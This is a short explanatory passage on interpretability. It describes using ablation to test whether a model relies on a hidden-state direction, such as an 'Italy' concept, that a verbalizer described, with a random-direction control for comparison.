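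Only ablation tests whether the inspected model uses what the verbalizer described. To run it, a researcher must first find a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to the description. For "Italy", this could be the average difference between states from texts about Italy and states from texts about other countries. The researcher would remove that direction from the Colosseum state and ask the inspected model for the country, then repeat the test with a random direction of the same size to see how much damage any such change does. If only removing the "Italy" direction changes the answer, the model depended on that direction, even if the verbalizer didn't get "Italy" from the state.
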